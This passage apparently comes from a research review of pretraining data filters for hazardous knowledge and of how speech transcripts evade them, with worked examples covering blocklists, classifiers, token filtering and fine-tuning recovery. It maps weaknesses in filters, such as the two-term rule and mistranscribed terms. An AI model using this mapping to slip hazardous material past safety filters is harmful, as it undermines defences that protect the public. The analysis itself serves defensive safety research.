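Even if the recognizer gets all of the baker's words right, the transcript lacks "sourdough", "basket" and "floured", because the baker doesn't name what viewers can see. "This" and "him" refer to the dough, and "here" refers to the basket. The only word that suggests food is "fridge", which is weak evidence of bread. A person who had read the previous minute would have no trouble recognizing the topic, so a classifier that reads the whole lesson may do well where one that reads short passages fails.

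Digression weakens the signal in a different way. If a 300-word recipe contains 30 bread terms, they make up 10% of its words. A 2,000-word transcript might contain 40, but they would make up only 2%. A classifier that requires 5% would flag the recipe and miss the transcript. Splitting the transcript into passages helps if the bread terms are close together, but it also produces passages like the one about the baker's sister.

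Web pages usually have a title and headings, which often name the subject. A transcript has neither unless the developer adds them. Putting the video's title and description at the top of every passage before filtering would be an easy way to restore some of this context, if the title is accurate.

These mechanisms are plausible, and the call-center results fit them, but researchers have measured their effect on filters far less carefully than the effect of transcription errors.

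### Quality filters and casual language

Quality filters pose a related problem because many reward text that resembles edited prose. A common method is to train a classifier with Wikipedia pages as good examples and spam as bad ones. *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) cites evidence that this can remove good text in dialect or colloquial language. Filters based on perplexity have a similar bias. According to *propella-1* (2026), they score Wikipedia-like text and fluent nonsense well but penalize conversation and technical writing. A transcript of an ordinary cooking lesson might therefore score worse than a fluent paragraph that Whisper hallucinated.

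Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, tested 16 filters on African American Language, a variety of English with its own consistent grammar. Most of the filters were more likely to keep mainstream English. The researchers also estimated how much African American Language several large corpora contain:

| Corpus | Filtering | Share of documents |
|---|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2 | Relatively light | 0.18% |
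| C4 without its word blocklist | Moderate | 0.11% |
| C4 with its word blocklist | Moderate | 0.07% |
| FineWeb-Edu | Strict, for educational content | 0.0009% |

The two versions of C4 make the fairest comparison, since they differ only in the blocklist. The blocklist removed about 8% of all documents but 37% of those that a classifier had labeled as African American Language. But when native speakers checked samples of the documents labeled this way, they found features of the dialect in only 23% to 45%, depending on the classifier's confidence score. Some of the rest were lists of search terms and musicians' names.

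A professor's lecture may be informal without being in dialect. But casual speech and dialect both differ from encyclopedic prose, so a filter that scores such prose highly is likely to score both lower.

Developers have some reason for this preference. *Register Always Matters* reports that a model trained on web text from the "spoken" register, mostly interviews and speeches, did noticeably worse on benchmarks than one trained on how-to pages. Scores also fell when spoken text replaced part of a mixture of the best registers. The benchmarks included science exams and tests of general knowledge, so they may give too little weight to what people learn from conversation. Instructional narration has the purpose of a how-to page but the form of speech, and these results don't show which matters more.

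Quality filtering can also make a later hazard filter appear to work better than it does. Transcripts that pass a strict quality filter will tend to be the ones most like written pages, and a hazard filter trained on written pages should do better on those than on raw transcripts. A developer who tested the hazard filter only on the transcripts that passed would overestimate its recall on the rest, which would matter if the developer later relaxed the quality filter to get more data.

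### Tested remedies

One remedy is to train classifiers on the kind of text they will classify. An experiment by Pelloin and colleagues, in which models sorted news items by subject, gives some idea of how much this helps. They fine-tuned each language model on labeled transcripts of the items, which averaged 92 seconds and fell into 14 subjects.

| Model | F1 after one round | F1 after ten rounds |
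|---|---|---|
| Learned mostly from writing | 0.780 | 0.809 |
| Learned only from transcripts | 0.811 | 0.824 |

After one round of training on labeled transcripts, the model that had learned from writing was barely better than a simple classifier based on word counts, which scored 0.777. More rounds halved its disadvantage. A developer with an existing hazard filter might therefore improve it considerably by training it further on labeled transcripts, without building a new model from speech. However, *GSLM2* (2026) reports that a text model trained on automatic transcripts improved modestly at telling real words from invented ones but did about the same on tests of grammar and story endings.

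Another remedy is to correct the transcript before filtering it. A language model could probably change "polish" back to "poolish" in a passage about flour and yeast. But *Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts* (2026) reports that correctors without access to the audio also introduce errors into words that were right. A developer could limit this risk by filtering both versions and removing a document if the filter flags either one. Correction could then add false positives, but it could not make the filter miss anything it would have caught in the original.

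Simpler corrections have had little success. To help systems that answer spoken questions, Bao had Whisper transcribe each question five times with different amounts of randomness, in case one attempt got the names right. In a separate test, Bao replaced each name with the most similar-sounding one in an index. Neither method repaired most of the damage. Matching by sound would also be awkward for a blocklist, because a filter that treated "need" as a possible "knead" would flag nearly every transcript. It should work better for long terms that don't sound like anything common.

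A classifier can also work directly from the audio. In one test described in *Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing* (2026), Whisper transcribed the command "heat down", spoken over background noise, as "feet down". A language model given the transcript classified the command as a request to deactivate the feet, while a model given the audio correctly classified it as a request to turn down the heat.

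Audio doesn't help reliably, however. In Ivry and Watanabe's tests, giving Gemini the audio along with Whisper's transcript did not restore its lost sensitivity, though it did improve Gemini's ranking of the dialogues by severity. Of Bell and colleagues' four toxicity classifiers, the one that used audio had the lowest F1 score. Neither it nor the text classifier trained on online comments made false positives on clips that people found ambiguous. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* reports that freely available audio models did no better than a language model given transcripts, even at recognizing emotion and sarcasm.

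The quality of the recognizer may decide which approach is better. *From Sound to Sense* (2026) tested systems that find an object in an aerial image from a spoken description:

| Input | Objects found |
|---|---|
| Transcript from a weak recognizer | 53.0% |
| Audio | 72.0% |
| Transcript from a strong recognizer | 80.8% |
| Correct text | 81.0% |

Finding objects in images is very different from filtering a corpus, but the pattern makes sense. Audio is most useful when the transcript is bad, and a developer who still has the audio can usually transcribe it again with a better recognizer.

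The best-supported way to handle informal wording is to replace the phrase list with a language model that reads a description of the topic. In Rahbar and colleagues' tests, a cheaper model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, had 78.6% recall and higher precision than the phrase list. It cost one cent per thousand decisions of about 100 tokens each, or $0.10 per million tokens. At that price, checking the 11.4 billion tokens in a million hours of speech would cost about $1,100 per topic. Developers could afford that for dozens of topics, but nobody has shown that the model would do as well on long tutorials as on short customer remarks.

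### What carries over to hazard filters

Classifiers for hazardous subjects probably also depend on a few words, and may do so more than classifiers for insults. Technical subjects rely on rare words, which speech recognizers tend to get wrong, whereas insults are mostly common words.

Phrase lists should be weak on instructional transcripts too, because people who explain a task aloud use pronouns and everyday names whether or not the task is dangerous. Hearing tone of voice probably won't bring the same benefit, because tone can separate a joke from a threat but reveals little about whether a calm technical explanation is hazardous.

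The published precision figures would not hold for filtering hazardous passages, which are much rarer than the topics in these tests. About 24% of the examples in the call-center test were true matches. At that rate, Gemini 3 Flash's precision of 86.6% implies that it wrongly matched about 4% of the examples that weren't. If a developer wanted to remove a subject that appears in 100 of a million transcript passages, a model with the same recall and false positive rate would find 83 of them and flag about 40,000 harmless passages.

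A corpus developer might tolerate this many false alarms, though a call center could not. Removing only the flagged passages would remove about 4% of the harmless text, but removing every transcript with a flagged passage would remove far more. If errors are independent, a harmless transcript of 20 passages has a 1 − 0.96^20, or about 56%, chance of at least one flag. Classifying passages separately is therefore useful for finding a brief hazardous section in a long video only if the developer also removes text by passage or uses a stricter threshold.

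Some missed transcripts may be less harmful than others. A transcription error that hides a key term from a filter also hides it from the model in training, which could make the passage less useful as instruction. A fall in the filter's recall could therefore overstate the increase in what a model learns. However, the model may still work out the missing term from context or from other documents, so such errors are not a reliable safeguard.

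Researchers could measure the effects of transcription errors and informal speech separately by training a filter on web pages, then testing it on web pages, human transcripts of videos, and automatic transcripts of the same videos. They could use a harmless subject such as woodworking. The difference in recall between the web pages and the human transcripts would mostly reflect the way people speak, and the difference between the human and automatic transcripts would reflect the recognizer's errors.

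## Experiments on removing hazardous text before training

Several research groups have removed text about a chosen subject from a corpus, trained a model on the rest, and tested how much the model still knew. They found that filtering can greatly reduce a model's knowledge of the subject with little harm to its other abilities. None of them reported how well their filters worked on transcripts of real videos. If the filters perform poorly on transcripts, the effect on the model's knowledge would depend on how the filters work and on how much a model can learn from the documents they miss.

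### A blocklist followed by a classifier

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed public account of a hazard filter. The researchers wanted to know whether a model that never learned certain biology would be hard to teach that biology later. The question matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and train further. They used the subject matter of WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test, as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. The test covers biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself.

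Their filter works in three steps:

1. A program searches every document for terms on a blocklist. It keeps any document with fewer than two listed terms, and nothing examines that document again.
2. Documents with two or more listed terms go to a classifier, a version of the small language model ModernBERT that the researchers had trained on 198,184 labeled documents.
3. The classifier scores a long document in chunks. If any chunk scores above a threshold, the program removes the whole document.

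To build the blocklist, the researchers had a language model extract technical terms from 15,231 papers on the target subject and discard those that didn't suggest a risk. They also dropped terms that were common in other biology papers, which left 6,178. In the main corpus, 8.4% of documents contained at least two of these terms, and only those documents went to the classifier.

The whole filtering process took about 0.83% as much computation as training the model, and about half of that went into generating synthetic documents to train the classifier. O'Brien and colleagues also tested a stricter version that skips the classifier and removes every document with two listed terms.

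The filter was designed to remove too much rather than too little. The classifier's threshold was only 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1. Even with the classifier, the filter discarded a Wikipedia article about a college basketball tournament that ended early because of COVID-19.

### What the filtered models knew

The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion came from web pages, and the last 50 billion were half web pages and half more specialized text, including research papers, Wikipedia and instruction-following exercises.

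A model can score 46% on WMDP-Bio by always choosing the longest answer, so O'Brien and colleagues removed the questions that three other models all answered correctly from the answer choices alone. They also ran a harder version in which the model rates each answer separately and can't compare them. Random guessing scores 25% on both versions.

| Filter | Multiple choice | Answers rated separately | Average of four general tests |
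|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Blocklist alone throughout | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist alone, with the classifier added for the last 50 billion tokens | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Blocklist and classifier throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

On the multiple-choice questions, the filters removed 40% to 50% of the model's advantage over guessing, and on the harder version they removed nearly all of it. General ability hardly changed. The apparent gain in two rows comes mostly from a single test, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage.

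The researchers tested whether further training could restore the missing knowledge, using 305 million tokens of papers about the target subject. The filtered models remained substantially resistant through 10,000 steps, more than ten times as much training as earlier safeguards had withstood. Circuit breaking, which scrambles a finished model's processing of a subject, quickly lost its effect even when the further training used harmless Wikipedia text.

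Other studies differ widely in how much text a filtered model needs to catch up with an unfiltered one. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for hazardous text and removed the most medical fifth of a corpus of educational web pages. Their largest model, with about a billion parameters, needed 100,000 tokens of medical papers to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) removed biology articles from Wikipedia, and their model needed 85 million tokens of biology to catch up, more than half of the roughly 137 million tokens the filter had removed.

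The choice of test probably explains much of this gap. The unfiltered model in the medical experiment had learned from web pages, so the filtered model needed only a little training on papers to match it, perhaps mostly because that training taught it how papers are written. The unfiltered Wikipedia model, however, had already trained on the kind of article used in the test. O'Brien and colleagues tested how soon a model could answer questions about the facts, which neither of these results shows.

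Filtering also cannot stop a model from using hazardous text it is given after training, and better recall would not change this. When O'Brien and colleagues put a relevant passage in the prompt, the filtered models could use it to answer questions. A model that can search the web could therefore read a transcript that had been filtered out of its training data.

### Synthetic lectures in place of real ones

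O'Brien and colleagues' labeled examples were almost all scientific papers, and they warned that a classifier trained on papers might not recognize the same knowledge in a lecture transcript. So they had a language model rewrite each paper on the target subject as a lecture, an exam and an article, and used these versions to train and test the filter.

The blocklist's recall on the test documents was 98%. The researchers didn't break this down by document type, but the test set had 10,809 documents on the target subject, about 2,450 of them synthetic lectures, and the blocklist missed about 190. Its recall on lectures was therefore at least about 92%, which assumes that every missed document was a lecture.

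Real narration would be harder to filter. The model that wrote the rewrites was instructed to use a conversational tone but keep all technical terms and figures. The rewrites contain no misheard words or odd pronouns for objects, such as "him" for dough. They therefore test whether the filter can handle a perfectly transcribed, well-prepared lecture.

The 98% figure may also overstate recall on ordinary web pages. The test set included web pages only if the blocklist had already escalated them, so it excluded any hazardous pages the blocklist missed. The researchers did not measure recall on the actual corpus because labeling enough of it would have been too much work. Their listed sources include no transcript collection, though the web pages could include transcripts published on websites.

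### What transcription errors do to the two-term rule

The rule that a document needs two listed terms makes it possible to estimate the effect of transcription errors. Suppose a blocklist about bread includes "poolish", "levain", "autolyse" and "banneton" (a proofing basket). A speaker uses n different terms from the list, and each has a probability p of appearing correctly in the transcript at least once. If the errors are independent, the chance that the filter escalates the transcript is:

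P(escalated) = 1 − (1 − p)^n − n × p × (1 − p)^(n − 1)

The formula subtracts the chance that no term survives and the chance that exactly one does.

| Different listed terms spoken | p = 0.9 | p = 0.75 | p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 81% | 56% | 25% |
| 3 | 97% | 84% | 50% |
| 4 | 99.6% | 95% | 69% |
| 8 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 96% |

A transcript reaches the classifier only if it contains at least two listed terms. If the speaker uses eight, the speech recognizer can miss several and the transcript will still be escalated, but if the speaker uses only two, it must get both right. Transcription errors lower p, the chance that a spoken term is transcribed correctly. Informal speech lowers n, the number of listed terms spoken, as when a baker says "pop him in here" without using the word "banneton". The two effects compound to make escalation less likely, and a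 transcript won't be escalated if the speaker uses only one listed term, even if the speech recognizer is perfect.

Repetition makes escalation more likely by raising p, the chance that the recognizer gets a term right at least once. If the recognizer gets a term right half the time, p is 0.875 for a term that the baker says three times. A transcript with two such terms has a 77% chance of escalation, compared with 25% if the baker says each term once.

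But if the recognizer gets each term either always right or always wrong, its errors are no longer independent, and the chance is 25% again no matter how often a term is repeated.

Errors can also cluster by recording. Suppose the recognizer gets every listed term right in 90% of videos and none in the other 10%, because of noise or an unfamiliar accent. The average p is still 0.9, but the filter misses one in ten of the transcripts with four listed terms, instead of about one in 270. But for transcripts with only two listed terms, clustering raises the chance of escalation from 81% to 90%.

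O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist can miss hazardous text even in a correct transcript. Many of its terms contain digits, hyphens or Greek letters, which a speech recognizer may spell out, as in "double zero flour" for "00 flour".

Overall recall depends on both the filter and the classifier. If the filter escalates 81% of the relevant transcripts and the classifier flags 90% of those, overall recall is 73%. The classifier may also do worse on transcripts than on written text, as classifiers for some other tasks do.

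### Anthropic's experiment

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's experiment on removing information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers compared six ways of scoring documents, from matching a list of names to giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a written description of what counts as harmful. They then trained pairs of models from scratch, one of each pair on filtered text and the other on the same number of unfiltered documents.

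The researchers had no labeled documents, so they tested the scoring methods on synthetic ones. Claude wrote answers to dangerous questions for the harmful examples and to ordinary science questions for the harmless ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best classifier, with an F1 score of 0.96, but it was too expensive to run on a whole corpus. The researchers instead used a much smaller model trained for the task, which scored 0.94.

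Filtering with the small classifier lowered accuracy on questions about hazardous knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing scores 25%, so the model's advantage over guessing fell by a third, from 8.7 points to 5.8. The researchers found no significant loss in general knowledge, science, mathematics, prose or code.

When Chen and colleagues combined the small classifier with Sonnet in a two-step filter, the model trained on the filtered text scored slightly higher on the hazardous questions than the model trained on unfiltered text, even though Sonnet had been the best classifier in the synthetic test. They suggest that real documents may differ too much from the synthetic ones. Rambling narration is probably even less like a model's answer to an exam question than a typical web page is, so a high score on synthetic text is weak evidence that a filter will work on transcripts.

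Unlike the two-term rule, their list of names scored a document by how densely those names appeared, so a long transcript with many digressions would score lower than a short page with the same names. Adding the list to the classifier did not consistently help, perhaps because the classifier already caught most of the same documents.

Chen and colleagues don't say what their corpus contained, so it is unclear whether it included transcripts. They also don't report recall separately for each source.

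### Removing tokens instead of documents

A filter that removes whole documents is a poor fit for a long video with one hazardous passage. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested a method that removes only the relevant tokens. (Alec Radford also led the work on Whisper.)

The researchers used medicine as a harmless stand-in for hazardous knowledge and tried to remove it while preserving knowledge of biology. They first labeled the medical tokens in a sample of documents using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a language model's internal activity into features that people can interpret. They then trained a small classifier on these labels and used it to mark the medical tokens in the whole corpus. In one version of the method, the new model reads the marked tokens but doesn't learn to predict them. In the other, a placeholder replaces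 them.

The researchers trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. When placeholders replaced the filtered tokens, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. With document filtering, it did as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the computation. The largest models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and token filtering slightly reduced their knowledge of biology but not of more distant subjects. Restoring the token-filtered model's medical knowledge took about 13 times as much further training on medical papers as restoring that of a model that had "unlearned" medicine after training.

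Token filtering could suit transcripts well, but a classifier must first recognize the relevant words. When Rathi and Radford labeled their examples, they began with clearly medical tokens and spread the label to neighboring ones, so that it covered all of "insert the catheter", not just "catheter". If a speech recognizer had replaced "catheter" with an everyday word, the phrase would have had no clearly medical token from which to spread the label. Their finished classifier reads the text on both sides of each token, which might help it recover the meaning, but they did not test this.

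About three quarters of the classifier's training documents were academic papers and the rest were web pages. The language models trained on FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational web pages with no separate source of transcripts. Its strict quality filter probably removed most casual narration. The researchers report F1 scores on these web pages of 0.894 for tokens and 0.941 for whole documents, but not recall by source.

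### How much a model learns from missed text

A filter that removes 99% of the text on a subject may remove much less than 99% of what a model learns about it. Shilov and colleagues tested this with children's stories in English and Spanish. They treated Spanish as the subject to remove and varied the share of Spanish stories that the filter missed. The model's ability to predict Spanish rose quickly when even a few Spanish stories remained.

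If each additional document improves a model less than the one before, a filter can remove most of the text on a subject and still leave much of the gain from it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model's score on a woodworking test rises by 5 points for every tenfold increase in woodworking text above 10,000 tokens. A corpus with 100 million such tokens then adds 20 points. A filter that removes 99% of them leaves one million, which still add 10 points, half of the original gain.

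Rathi and Radford found a similar pattern when they randomly flipped some of their classifier's labels. The first few extra errors made filtering much less effective, and further errors had less effect. They also note that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned basic French from short French passages in English documents.

Languages may be a misleading guide to technical knowledge, however. Almost any Spanish story teaches common Spanish words, so a model can learn many of them from a few stories. A missed video about one woodworking joint teaches little about the others, and a model may not retain a detail that appears only once in its training text. In *Deep Ignorance*, the filter very likely missed some documents, yet the models scored close to chance on the harder version of the test, which also suggests that some misses are tolerable.

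Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as their models grew, but they warn that much larger models might learn from the few samples the filter misses. Shilov and colleagues point to research on deliberately planted documents, in which the number needed to change a model's behavior stayed roughly constant as models grew. If the same is true of hazardous text, a filter that misses a fixed share of hazardous documents would do worse on a bigger corpus, because more of them would remain. Ordinary transcripts may have less effect than planted documents because they are not written to manipulate a model.

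A newer method from Shilov and colleagues could limit the harm from hazardous text that filters miss. It reserves a small part of the model for the unwanted subject, confines what the model learns from labeled documents to that part, and deletes it after training. Documents that were missed in labeling tend to affect the same part. In one test, a model trained this way on 144 million tokens of missed Spanish text retained only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from about one million. The method slows learning of other subjects by about 5%.

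Glarou and Jaggi instead use some of the removed documents to train the model against the subject, adjusting it at regular intervals during ordinary training to predict those documents worse. For their largest model, this increased the further training needed to undo the filtering from 0.10 million to 2.09 million tokens. The effect extended to medical papers and exam questions that they had not used this way, so it might also extend to transcripts that a filter missed, but they did not vary their classifier's accuracy to test this.

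### Whether missed transcripts matter

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), filtering works against some unwanted capabilities, but high costs, filtering errors and damage to data quality make it hard to apply to very large datasets. Filters' weak performance on transcripts is one such error, though arguably a minor one.

Transcripts are a small part of most corpora. A million hours of speech would make up about 0.1% of a ten-trillion-token corpus, and written sources contain far more technical instruction. Suppose a corpus has 990 web pages and 10 transcripts about an advanced baking technique, and a filter catches 98% of the pages but only 70% of the transcripts. About 20 pages and 3 transcripts remain, and overall recall is 97.7%, close to the 98% for pages alone. If those 20 pages cover the technique fully, a model gains little from the transcripts.

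Most of the documents that O'Brien and colleagues removed from the last phase of training also came from research papers. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they had trained the filter mainly on papers, so it may be best at finding them.

The concern is that transcripts become more important as filters for written text improve. In the baking example, transcripts made up 1% of the relevant documents before filtering and 13% afterwards. If the filter removed 99.9% of the web pages, about one page would remain alongside the 3 transcripts, and most of what the model could still learn about the technique would come from speech.

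Current tests might also not cover the practical details that some narration adds. The WMDP-Bio questions draw on scientific papers, so a model could learn a useful detail from a video transcript that the filter missed without scoring higher. More generally, researchers have not established which training content produces which capabilities, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026).

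On this evidence, the gap is probably minor for knowledge that papers and web pages cover well, at least with today's filters, but it could be serious for practical knowledge that people mostly pass on by demonstrating and explaining it. The *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists shared filters for weapons-related text as a research priority. If developers adopt the same filter and it handles transcripts badly, all of them will have the same weakness.

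Cost is a poor reason to leave the gap open. A developer could skip the blocklist for transcripts and run the classifier on all of them, so that no transcript would escape because it had lost a term. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and the version of ModernBERT in *Deep Ignorance* has 395 million parameters. For a million hours of speech, that gives:

2 × 395 million × 11.4 billion tokens ≈ 9 × 10^18 operations

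This is about 0.03% of the computation that O'Brien and colleagues used to train one of their models, and a far smaller share of the computation used to train a leading model. The developer could also set a stricter threshold for transcripts than for web pages, since wrongly discarding a third of the transcripts would remove only about 0.03% of a ten-trillion-token corpus. The classifier would still have to learn from labeled examples of real narration.
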